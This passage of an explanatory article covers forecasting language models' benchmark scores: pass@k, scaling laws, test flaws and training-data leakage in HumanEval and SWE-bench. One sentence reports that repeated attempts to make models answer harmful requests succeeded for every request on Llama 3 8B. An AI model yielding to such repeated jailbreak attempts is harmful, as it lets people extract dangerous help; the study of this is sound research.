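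Chen and colleagues found that pass@1, the share of problems solved with one attempt each, followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size. They fitted the curve to models they had already tested, all trained on the same kind of data. A 12-billion-parameter GPT model with no special training on code scored 0%, while a 300-million-parameter Codex model scored 13.2%. A curve of pass rate against compute is therefore useful only if the share of code in the training data stays about the same.

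### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast made with this formula:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. This k is unrelated to the k in pass@k. E_P is an average over a set of problems, P. The left-hand side is the average of the logarithms of the pass rates on each problem, with the sign reversed. It is zero for a model that always succeeds, and according to the formula it falls as a power law as compute increases.

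OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended.

Such a long reach makes hard problems difficult to include. Suppose that ten times the compute halves −log(pass rate) on every problem. A model with a thousandth of the compute then has a value eight times as high, so its pass rate is the eighth power of the large model's:

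| Large model's pass rate | Pass rate with 1,000 times less compute |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000001 |

On the last problem, the small model would need about 100 million attempts to expect one success. If it never succeeds, its estimated pass rate is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

OpenAI dealt with this by using only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given many samples. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast therefore excluded the problems on which a large model is most likely to show an ability that small ones lack. OpenAI conjectured that the formula holds for all HumanEval problems, but it can't test this with its method.

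The report shows results for only the third easiest group, where the prediction was very close. If the groups were equal in size, this one contained about 25 problems. OpenAI writes that the predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

Other researchers can't check OpenAI's fit or repeat it with the same models. The GPT-4 Technical Report gives the formula, how OpenAI selected problems, the limit on the smaller models' compute and a chart for one group of problems, which shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It doesn't give the values of α and k, the problems in each group or the numerical errors for the six forecasts. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

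GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval, but its technical report contains no forecast of that figure. OpenAI did predict an average of log pass rates on selected problems from much smaller models, which is an achievement, but a narrower one than predicting the benchmark score.

The report also names some abilities that remained hard to predict, with examples from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One task, hindsight neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time instead of the outcome. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI notes that performance on individual HumanEval problems can also get worse with scale.

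### Averaging before or after the logarithm

The average of the logarithms can be very different from the logarithm of the average. For two problems with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.001, the negative logarithms are about 0.11 and 6.91, which average 3.51. But the average pass rate is 0.4505, and its negative logarithm is 0.80.

The two quantities also change differently with scale. Suppose again that ten times the compute halves the negative logarithm on each problem:

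| Compute | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average of −log | Average pass rate | −log of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.001 | 3.51 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.032 | 1.75 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.974 | 0.178 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.987 | 0.422 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.993 | 0.649 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The average of the logarithms halves at every step, so it follows a power law exactly. The logarithm of the average falls slowly at first and faster later, so a power law fitted to its first two values would predict an average pass rate of 0.60 in the last row, well below the actual 0.82.

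If every problem follows a power law with the same exponent, OpenAI's quantity must follow one too. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) offers a reason why single problems might behave this way. It treats the probability of a correct answer as a product of token probabilities, as in the exact-match formula. It then assumes that one correct answer is much more probable than the others, that the loss on each of its tokens can fall to zero, and that all these losses fall at the same rate. Under these assumptions, the pass probability is exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters. The first assumption is doubtful for code, since many different programs can pass.

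OpenAI's quantity also has two practical drawbacks. First, it depends heavily on the hardest problems. If the pass rate on the hard problem in the table rose from 0.001 to 0.002, the average negative logarithm would fall by 0.35, while the average pass rate would rise by only 0.0005. Second, a correct forecast of it doesn't determine the benchmark score, because models with the same average negative logarithm can have different scores. A model with a pass rate of 0.5 on every problem has an average negative logarithm of 0.69 and a score of 50%. A model with a pass rate of 1 on half the problems and 0.25 on the rest has the same average but a score of 62.5%.

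Later researchers have mostly fitted the logarithm of the average pass rate instead of the average of the logarithms. Krajewski and colleagues did this with pass@1, and their forecasts for HumanEval missed by 1.7 points on average. They kept every problem but left out models that scored less than five points above chance, whereas OpenAI left out hard problems. In their work on generated answers, Schaeffer and colleagues cite the GPT-4 report as the motivation for their formula, but they too take the logarithm of the average. They also add a floor to the power law and test it on math problems instead of code.

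So neither study repeats OpenAI's test. Krajewski and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a developer can forecast a whole coding benchmark, though they extrapolate over a much shorter distance. Their power law is an empirical finding, and the table shows that it needn't follow from regular behaviour on single problems. A benchmark with problems of widely varying difficulty could still roughly follow a power law over the range they measured.

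### How weak and unfair tests change the curve

A pass rate measures ability only as well as the tests separate working programs from broken ones. Suppose weak tests let through 10% of wrong programs. A model that writes correct programs 5% of the time would score 14.5%, and one that does so 90% of the time would score 91%, so the bottom of the curve of score against scale would rise most. If unfair tests instead rejected every correct program on a fifth of the problems, the same two models would score 4% and 72%, so the top of the curve would fall most.

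Both kinds of error exist in widely used benchmarks. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many tests to HumanEval, using correct programs to check the output of generated ones. On the resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, almost all pass rates fell, by up to 19.3% for a single attempt, because many programs that had counted as correct were wrong.

The effect of weak tests on a scaling curve depends on which wrong programs pass them. In the example above, the same share of wrong programs passed for both models. In practice, a weaker model's wrong programs may crash at once, while a stronger model's may fail only on an empty list or a negative number. Weak tests would then inflate the stronger model's score more. A forecaster would have to rescore models of several sizes with better tests to check whether this happens.

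### Leaked problems

A model can also pass a test because it saw the solution in training. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways benchmarks influence the models they are supposed to test.

The most direct way for benchmark problems to leak into training data is copying. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for HumanEval's prompts and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Ordinary filters often miss copies because renaming a variable changes a program's text but not what it does.

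Problems can also leak through synthetic data, which is exercises and solutions written by another model. Adding one popular synthetic dataset to a model's training raised its HumanEval score by 9% and its score on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, by 2%. Its score on LBPP, a new set the researchers made, didn't change. Finally, developers may choose between versions of a model by their HumanEval scores, which favours versions that happen to suit HumanEval.

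LBPP contains 161 problems by people with experience of competitive programming. They had to invent problems that a strong model couldn't solve, and reviewers rejected about a third of the suggestions. Every model the researchers tested did worse on LBPP than on HumanEval, and similar HumanEval scores could hide considerable differences:

| Model | HumanEval | LBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.92 | 0.50 |
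| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Codestral 22B | 0.82 | 0.40 |

These gaps don't prove leakage, because the problems in LBPP are harder by design. The experiment with synthetic data is better evidence that HumanEval scores can rise without a general improvement in coding. Even in that experiment, the model may have trained on similar exercises without seeing the HumanEval problems themselves.

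*Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) searched two large public collections of training data, the Pile and the Stack, and found solutions to a significant share of the problems in HumanEval and MBPP. For HumanEval, Matton and colleagues cite shares of 12.2% in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack. Models did much better on problems when they had seen similar solutions in training, and the difficulty or length of the problems didn't explain the difference.

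Krajewski and colleagues took 15% of their training tokens from a later version of the Stack, so memorised solutions may account for part of their HumanEval curve. If models of every size train on the same leaked problems, the curve can stay smooth and still overstate their ability to solve new ones. If only the largest model trains on leaked problems, it will score higher than an otherwise sound forecast predicts.

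Leakage can now affect almost a whole benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models (models without further training after pretraining) a few solved examples and a test problem, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some went on to write out other HumanEval problems in order, with the reference solutions. One output even reproduced a typo, "examble". A problem counted as leaked only if its description and reference solution both matched completely, apart from capitals and spacing. The last column below gives no credit for leaked problems:

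| Model | HumanEval problems leaked | Usual score | Score without leaked problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 98.78% | 25.76% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 100.00% | 3.66% |

The leaked share was 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Hy3-preview-Base. The adjusted scores probably underestimate ability, since a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. The check can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval with more tests, yet only 6.1% of it counted as leaked for ERNIE. This is probably because HumanEval+'s reference solutions are worded differently, so better tests alone don't remove the contamination.

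Even tests that a model never receives can leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examined Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of longer computer tasks. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying the range of each voice. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its output included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. When it solved tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden requirements on 14.3% of tasks, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge produced these figures from only one attempt per task, but the four voice ranges are hard to explain as guesses.

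### When tests reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified uses problems from real software projects. A model receives a project's code and a report of a fault, then changes the code to fix it. The changed code must pass two sets of hidden tests: those that failed before the original programmers fixed the fault, and those that check that everything else still works. OpenAI made this 500-problem version in 2024 to remove unfair problems from the original SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each problem.

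Many unfair problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
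| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another, the original programmers fixed three faults together, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

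About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model without inside knowledge that failed them all could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so flaws in the tests might have slowed progress more than the models' limits did. The ceiling is approximate, because some of the flawed problems were very difficult rather than impossible, and OpenAI didn't audit the problems that o3 usually solved. Fitting an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100% to such scores would overestimate later models' scores.

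Leakage can push scores above this ceiling, which makes the curve even harder to interpret. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release history. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

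OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The group had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%. In February 2026, it upgraded its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), the test environment and the limits on text length. When it tested important models again, their scores rose significantly. A forecast therefore shouldn't fit one curve to results from before and after the upgrade, even though the problems and the models were the same.

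### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Better tests still can't show whether code is easy to maintain. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that assesses whether a project's maintainers would merge a change, or accept it into the project. Maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task.

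Some criteria are blockers, which a change must satisfy to be acceptable. Others cover qualities such as readability and style. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. If it passes them all, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

The grading combines several methods. Ordinary tests check the program's behaviour, and other programs check that the model hasn't changed too many files. Tests that the model writes must fail on the original code, which shows that they can detect the fault. A language model can adapt the reference tests to the submitted code so that they don't reject a solution over a function's name. Another language model reviews the quality of the code.

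On one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. It used the function for the first line of long warnings but sent the other lines directly to the same output. The program behaved correctly, but the change failed a blocker because a later edit to the function could separate the first line from the rest. HumanEval's method, which runs code and checks the results, would have accepted the change.

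Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing the same fault in a related part of the code that the prompt didn't mention. These are some of the scores from its release in October:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
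| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Opus 5.5 lost about a sixth of its score, while Kimi K3 lost three fifths. More blockers could produce this pattern, just as longer answers do under exact match. If a model meets each blocker independently with probability 0.95, going from 7 to 10 blockers lowers its chance of meeting them all from 70% to 60%. With a probability of 0.7, the chance falls from 8% to 3%, a much larger relative loss. The tasks changed as well, so it isn't possible to tell from the scores how much of the difference comes from the blockers.

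Cognition compares finished models from different developers at their best reasoning settings, so its results don't show how scores change with training compute. Lu and colleagues say they have no current plans to release the tasks, which should reduce leakage but makes the grading harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the earlier version "Not enough info". A forecast would also need the language models that adapt tests and review code to stay the same, since a new grader could change the scores of the same programs.

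## What do repeated attempts change?

A model that fails a problem on its first attempt may solve it on the second or the hundredth. The metric pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here is how pass@k grows for the largest Codex model on the three HumanEval problems from the previous section:

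| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Decode a scrambled string | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain from 1 to 10 attempts comes from the middle problem, and most of the gain from 10 to 100 comes from the hard one. The number of attempts therefore changes which problems affect the score most.

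Unlike majority voting, pass@k doesn't depend on how common any single wrong answer is. In the earlier voting example, a right answer with a probability of 0.35 usually lost to a more common wrong one, but pass@100 for that problem is almost 1. However, pass@k counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which attempt was correct. That is reasonable for code that a user can test. For a math problem, the scoring program can identify the correct attempt only because it has the reference answer, which a user with a new problem doesn't have.

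### Estimating pass@k without bias

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts and record whether any succeeded, but this gives only a 0 or a 1 for each problem. Chen and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval, instead drew n samples, with n at least as large as k, and counted the successes, s. They then calculated how often k of those samples, picked at random, would include a success:

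pass@k ≈ 1 − (n − s choose k) / (n choose k)

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of those selections that contain only failures.

Suppose 2 of 10 samples succeed and k is 3. There are 120 ways to pick 3 of the 10 samples, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 0.533.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repeats of the experiment. Each selection of 3 samples amounts to three independent attempts, so its chance of containing a success is exactly pass@3. The estimate averages over all 120 selections, and their overlap does not change the expected value of that average.

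A more obvious method puts the observed success rate, 2/10, into the formula for pass@k, which gives 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. That would be exactly right if the true success rate were 0.2. But the observed rate varies between experiments, and because the formula is curved, overestimates of the true rate raise the result less than underestimates lower it. With a true rate of 0.2 and 10 samples, this method gives 0.451 on average, while the unbiased estimate averages 0.488.

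### Success rates too small for one attempt to detect

A model that solves each of HumanEval's 164 problems with probability 0.0001 would score zero about 98% of the time if it had one attempt per problem. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it should succeed about 164 times in total. If a larger model had a success rate of 0.001, the extra attempts would show the tenfold improvement, but with one attempt per problem both models would most likely score zero or close to it.

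*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* builds a forecasting method on this idea. Its procedure, PassUntil, samples answers to a problem until r of them are correct, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that takes K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K. Easy problems need few samples, which leaves more computation for hard ones. Sampling stops after 10,000 attempts for HumanEval and 100,000 for the other tasks, so the resolution is finite in practice.

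The estimate r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the success rate that makes the observed result most probable, but it is biased upwards when r is small. With a true success rate of 0.01 and r = 1, the first attempt succeeds 1% of the time and gives an estimate of 1. These cases alone contribute 0.01 to the average estimate, which is about 0.047 once all other cases are included. With r = 2, the average is 0.019. For r = 1, the estimate is too high by a larger factor when success is rarer, so it would make small models look too good relative to large ones. The formula (r − 1)/(K − 1) avoids the bias if r is at least 2.

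The researchers trained two series of seven models, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. One series learned from code, the other from a mixture of code and general text. They used the six smaller models in each series to forecast the largest, assuming that the negative logarithm of the success rate follows a power law in model size. One version of the forecast fits a single curve to the average success rate on the benchmark. The other fits a curve to each problem and averages the predictions. Two HumanEval problems show why this might help:

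| Parameters | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 billion | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0.1 billion | 0.051 | 0 |
| 0.2 billion | 0.351 | 0 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.363 | 0.0006 |
| 0.9 billion | 0.568 | 0.0019 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.797 | 0.0081 |

The average of the two rates mostly reflects the easier problem, whose success rate is near its maximum, while the rate on the harder one has barely started to rise. All the rates in this table are multiples of 1/1,600 before rounding. This suggests the researchers took a fixed 1,600 samples, which would avoid the bias. For problems with too few successes to fit a curve, the researchers predicted the loss on the reference answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relation they had found on easier problems.

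These are the forecasts for the 2.4-billion-parameter models. Date Understanding asks questions about dates, and Emoji Movie asks for the film that a row of emojis describes:

| Task and training data | Actual success rate | Error, one curve | Error, a curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 0.0599 | 9.3% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 0.0428 | 21.3% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.0035 | 9.0% | 1.7% |
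| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.0026 | 8.7% | 19.3% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 0.05% error, the smallest of the four. Luck must have played a part, because the forecast missed by only 0.00003, while the measured rate would have a standard error of up to 0.0005 with 1,600 samples per problem. The forecasts also extrapolate only a short way, to the largest model, which has 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much compute. The two Emoji Movie forecasts are still informative despite errors of 9% and 19%, because ordinary scoring would probably have given every model in the series a zero.

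PassUntil works only on tasks where guessing scores about zero. On a multiple-choice test, random variation around the chance level can hide the small improvements the method is meant to detect. Guessing can also be a problem with written answers. The researchers removed 9 of 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film's title was a common word, such as "It", which models of every size produced by accident at similar rates. They also removed three date questions whose text contained the answer.

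Finer measurement didn't make every task predictable. The researchers also tested eight tasks that require a model to copy an unusual pattern from examples, such as writing 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five, success rates rose smoothly but increasingly faster than the power law, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

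The paper shows that needing several correct steps can't explain this acceleration if each step follows its own power law. The negative logarithms of the steps' success rates add up, and the slowest-improving step makes up more and more of the total. Suppose this value starts at 2 for both of two steps, and each increase in model size halves it for one and takes 10% off it for the other. The total falls by 30% with the first increase, 24% with the second and 19% with the third, so progress slows down. The researchers suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. They tested this only by showing that a curve with two mechanisms fits the data better. A simpler possibility is that the acceleration comes from averaging easy and hard questions, which can also make progress on the average speed up, as it did for the two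 problems used to compare OpenAI's averaging with the usual kind. The researchers fitted only the average because they assumed that the questions within each of these tasks were about equally difficult.

### Exponential for one problem, a power law for the benchmark

Pass@k raises a second forecasting question, which is how much the same model gains from more attempts. On a single problem, the failure rate falls exponentially. With a success rate of 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Whole benchmarks improve much more slowly. Brown and colleagues reported in 2024 that on math and coding problems, the average pass@k often followed a power law in the number of attempts:

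−log(average pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how both patterns can hold at once. The explanation lies in how the problems' success rates are distributed near zero. Here is an invented benchmark of 160 problems in which each tenfold drop in the success rate halves the number of problems, except that the last group has to stand in for all the harder ones. The last four columns give the number of problems that remain unsolved on average:

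| Success rate per attempt | Problems | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 27.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 36.2 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 19.8 | 18.1 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.00001 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.000001 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| All | 160 | 103.9 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 13.2 |

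Within each group, the failures disappear quickly once the number of attempts is large enough. But there is always a harder group left, and the total halves with every tenfold increase in attempts. That is a power law with an exponent b of about 0.3. (When the share of unsolved problems is small, it is almost equal to the negative logarithm of the average pass rate.)

The general result follows from a short calculation. Suppose that near zero, the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1), with a constant c. For small p, the failure rate (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the average failure rate is

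∫ c·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = c·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which contributes only a constant factor. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1). A benchmark with more problems near zero has a smaller b and gains less from extra attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in k requires this kind of distribution.

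Brown and colleagues' results for Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 MATH problems fit this explanation. As attempts increased, the failure rate fell exponentially on individual problems while the average followed a power law, and the distributions of success rates had roughly the required shape near zero. The explanation also fits an exception to the power law in other data. When researchers repeatedly tried to get several models to answer harmful requests, success with Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average down.

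The theory suggests that pass@k for large k can be forecast better by estimating the distribution of single-attempt success rates and calculating the averages from it than by extending a line through the averages. The estimate includes problems with no successes, because their number indicates how many success rates are too small to measure. On simulated data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the usual line fit's. On the real MATH results, where the true exponent is unknown, the two methods gave similar estimates. With either method, the forecast for many attempts depends on the few hardest problems. In a benchmark of 128 problems, only a handful may still be unsolved after 10,000 attempts.

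The power law may not hold on other benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that it appears partly because developers design benchmarks with a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to notice and report a neat pattern.

### Three laws for pretraining

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues study how the number of attempts changes the relation between pretraining and pass rates. They again used Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, because the family has saved checkpoints at many model sizes and known amounts of training data. The checkpoints span about five orders of magnitude of compute. Each checkpoint attempted 128 random problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. It made at least 16,384 attempts per problem, and up to 32,768 if successes were rare. Together, the models generated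 about 900 million solutions.

The researchers fitted three laws, with separate constants for each k:

| Predictor | Law for −log(pass@k) |
|---|---|
| Compute C | E₀ + C₀ / C^α |
| Parameters N and training tokens D | E₀ + N₀ / N^β + D₀ / D^γ |
| Average probability G of the reference solutions | ξ₀ + K₀·(−log G)^κ |

E₀ and ξ₀ are floors, which set a limit on the pass rate that no amount of improvement in the predictor can overcome.

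On GSM8K, the floor in the compute law fell from about 2 with one attempt to about zero with 100. The exponent α rose from 0.121 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000, so ten times the compute removes 24% of the part above the floor with one attempt and 58% with 10,000. MATH is harder, and its floor was still about 0.45 with 10,000 attempts, which corresponds to a maximum pass rate of 64%. Its exponent with 10,000 attempts was about 0.58, higher than GSM8K's.

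The floor disappears, as expected. A floor of 2 corresponds to a pass rate of e^(−2), or 13.5%. If a model had that chance of solving every problem on each attempt, at least one of 100 attempts would almost always succeed.

The floors with one attempt don't seem to be real limits. The law with separate terms for parameters and tokens had a floor of 3.87, which corresponds to a maximum pass rate of about 2%, although both laws describe the same models on the same problems. Other models of similar size have since solved more than 90% of GSM8K, so at most the floors may reflect limits of Pythia's training data and method. More likely, the highest scores were too low to show where the curve would level off.

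The first two laws should have the same floor because they are mathematically related. If a developer always divides compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the second law turns into the first, with

α = 1 / (1/β + 1/γ)

If β and γ are both 0.4, for instance, α is 0.2. An unbalanced model does worse than the compute law predicts. With these exponents, a model four times too large for its compute trains on a quarter of the ideal number of tokens and does only as well as a balanced model with 48% of the compute. Pythia models differ widely in this balance. After 300 billion tokens, the 12-billion-parameter model has trained on 25 tokens per parameter and the 1-billion-parameter model on 300. These differences may be why the law with separate terms fitted the observed scores more closely than the compute law did.

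### How far the forecasts reach

To test the laws as forecasts, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to predict the pass rate of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, which took about 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. They fitted each law using only checkpoints below some compute limit, then raised the limit step by step. In the GSM8K results below, one order of magnitude is a factor of ten in compute:

| Law | How close the largest fitted checkpoint must be for a reliable forecast | Range over which the fitted constants stay stable |
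|---|---|---|
| Compute | About 2 orders of magnitude for k = 1 and 100; about 1.5 for k = 10,000 | About 1.5 to 2.5 orders |
| Parameters and tokens | About 2 to 2.5 orders | About 1.5 to 2.5 orders |
| Reference solutions | Not stated as a single distance | About 5 orders |

The compute law can predict over a much smaller range of compute than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI left out the hardest problems and averaged the logarithms of the pass rates instead of the pass rates themselves.

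The five orders of magnitude for the third law mean that fits to models with as little as a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute gave nearly the same constants as a fit to all the models. Despite this stability, the law's forecast errors were comparable to those of the other two, slightly lower for small k and slightly higher for large k. To use the law before training a large model, a developer would also have to forecast separately the probability that model will give the reference solutions. On MATH, the exponent κ was stable over only about two orders of magnitude, while the compute law's α was stable over three.

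Performance scaled more steeply with more attempts, but the relative errors weren't lower. In the compute law, the relative error levelled off at about 0.1 for 1 and 100 attempts, but for 10,000 attempts, the paper states only that it levelled off below 1. Performance that improves quickly with compute can still be hard to extrapolate if the exponent is uncertain.

These errors are relative to −log(pass@k), not to the pass rate, which makes them hard to compare across different values of k. Two invented cases show the difference:

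| Attempts | Actual pass rate | Relative error in −log | Possible forecasts of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10% | 0.021 or 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 50% | 0.970 or 0.990 |

The second forecast has five times the relative error of the first, but it misses the pass rate by only about one percentage point, or about 1% of its value, while the first can be off by more than 40% of the actual rate. With 10,000 attempts, the best models in the study solved nearly all the GSM8K problems, so a large relative error there may matter little to someone who only wants the score.

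Guessing may also explain part of the high pass rates with this many attempts. Many GSM8K answers are small numbers. If a model that can't solve a problem writes the right number by guessing once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@1 is 0.001 but its pass@10,000 is above 0.9999. Guessing is less likely to succeed on problems with complicated answers, and even less likely for programs that have to pass good tests.

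### One formula for compute and attempts

The Pythia study fits new constants for each number of attempts. Krajewski and colleagues instead propose one formula for HumanEval that covers both compute C and attempts k:

log(−log Q) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k

Q is pass@k, and A, α, β and δ are constants that the researchers fit to the data. They based the formula on plots of −log Q against k. At a fixed training budget, the plot was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, which indicates a power law in k, and the line was steeper for larger budgets. The last term accounts for the change in slope by making the exponent of k equal to β + δ·log C. The exponent of C likewise depends on k, as it did for Pythia on math problems.

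Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models with less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and to at most 32 attempts, then tested it on the remaining data:

| | Mean absolute error | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Data used for the fit | 0.0111 | 6.30% |
| Held-out data | 0.0284 | 7.94% |

An average error of 2.8 percentage points is good for a formula with four constants, though it is larger than the 1.7 points for the single-attempt forecasts. The held-out data include both larger models and more attempts, so the averages don't show which is harder to extrapolate to.

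The mathematical argument for the formula is much weaker than the fit. Krajewski and colleagues start from the correct expression 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the success rate with one attempt, and show that it is never less than kq·e^(−kq). They then use this lower bound as an approximation to pass@k. It is close when kq is small, but it reaches its maximum of 0.37 at kq = 1 and falls after that, while the true value keeps rising. For q = 0.1:

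| Attempts | kq | True pass@k | kq·e^(−kq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.0005 |

The later steps contain errors too. The negative logarithm of kq·e^(−kq) includes −log k, but the paper has +log k. The last step replaces the logarithm of a sum with a sum of logarithms, which isn't valid in general. Krajewski and colleagues then drop one term, simplify another and fit all the coefficients freely. They describe the bound only as motivation for the formula, and the evidence for the formula comes from the measurements.

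The derivation also treats the benchmark as a single problem with success rate q. For a single problem, −log(pass@k) eventually falls exponentially, so even a correct version wouldn't produce a power law in k. The explanation by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues is more convincing because it derives the power law from the spread of difficulty across problems. It could also account for the steeper lines at larger budgets. If training leaves fewer problems with success rates near zero, the exponent b rises and extra attempts help more.

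That explanation doesn't require the exponent of k to change linearly with log C, although the formula assumes it does. If the lines get steeper as compute grows, the formula's exponent must reach zero at some small compute budget. Below that budget, the formula predicts that extra attempts lower the pass rate, which is impossible.

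## Which family is most predictable when the same models take all the tests?

Scoring methods are hard to compare across studies because the studies use different models, forecast ranges and ways of reporting errors. In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple published forecasts for a single set of models on tests from all four families. This allows a more direct comparison, although the tests differ in more than their scoring.

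### The models and the forecasts

The team completed 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The training data was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning.

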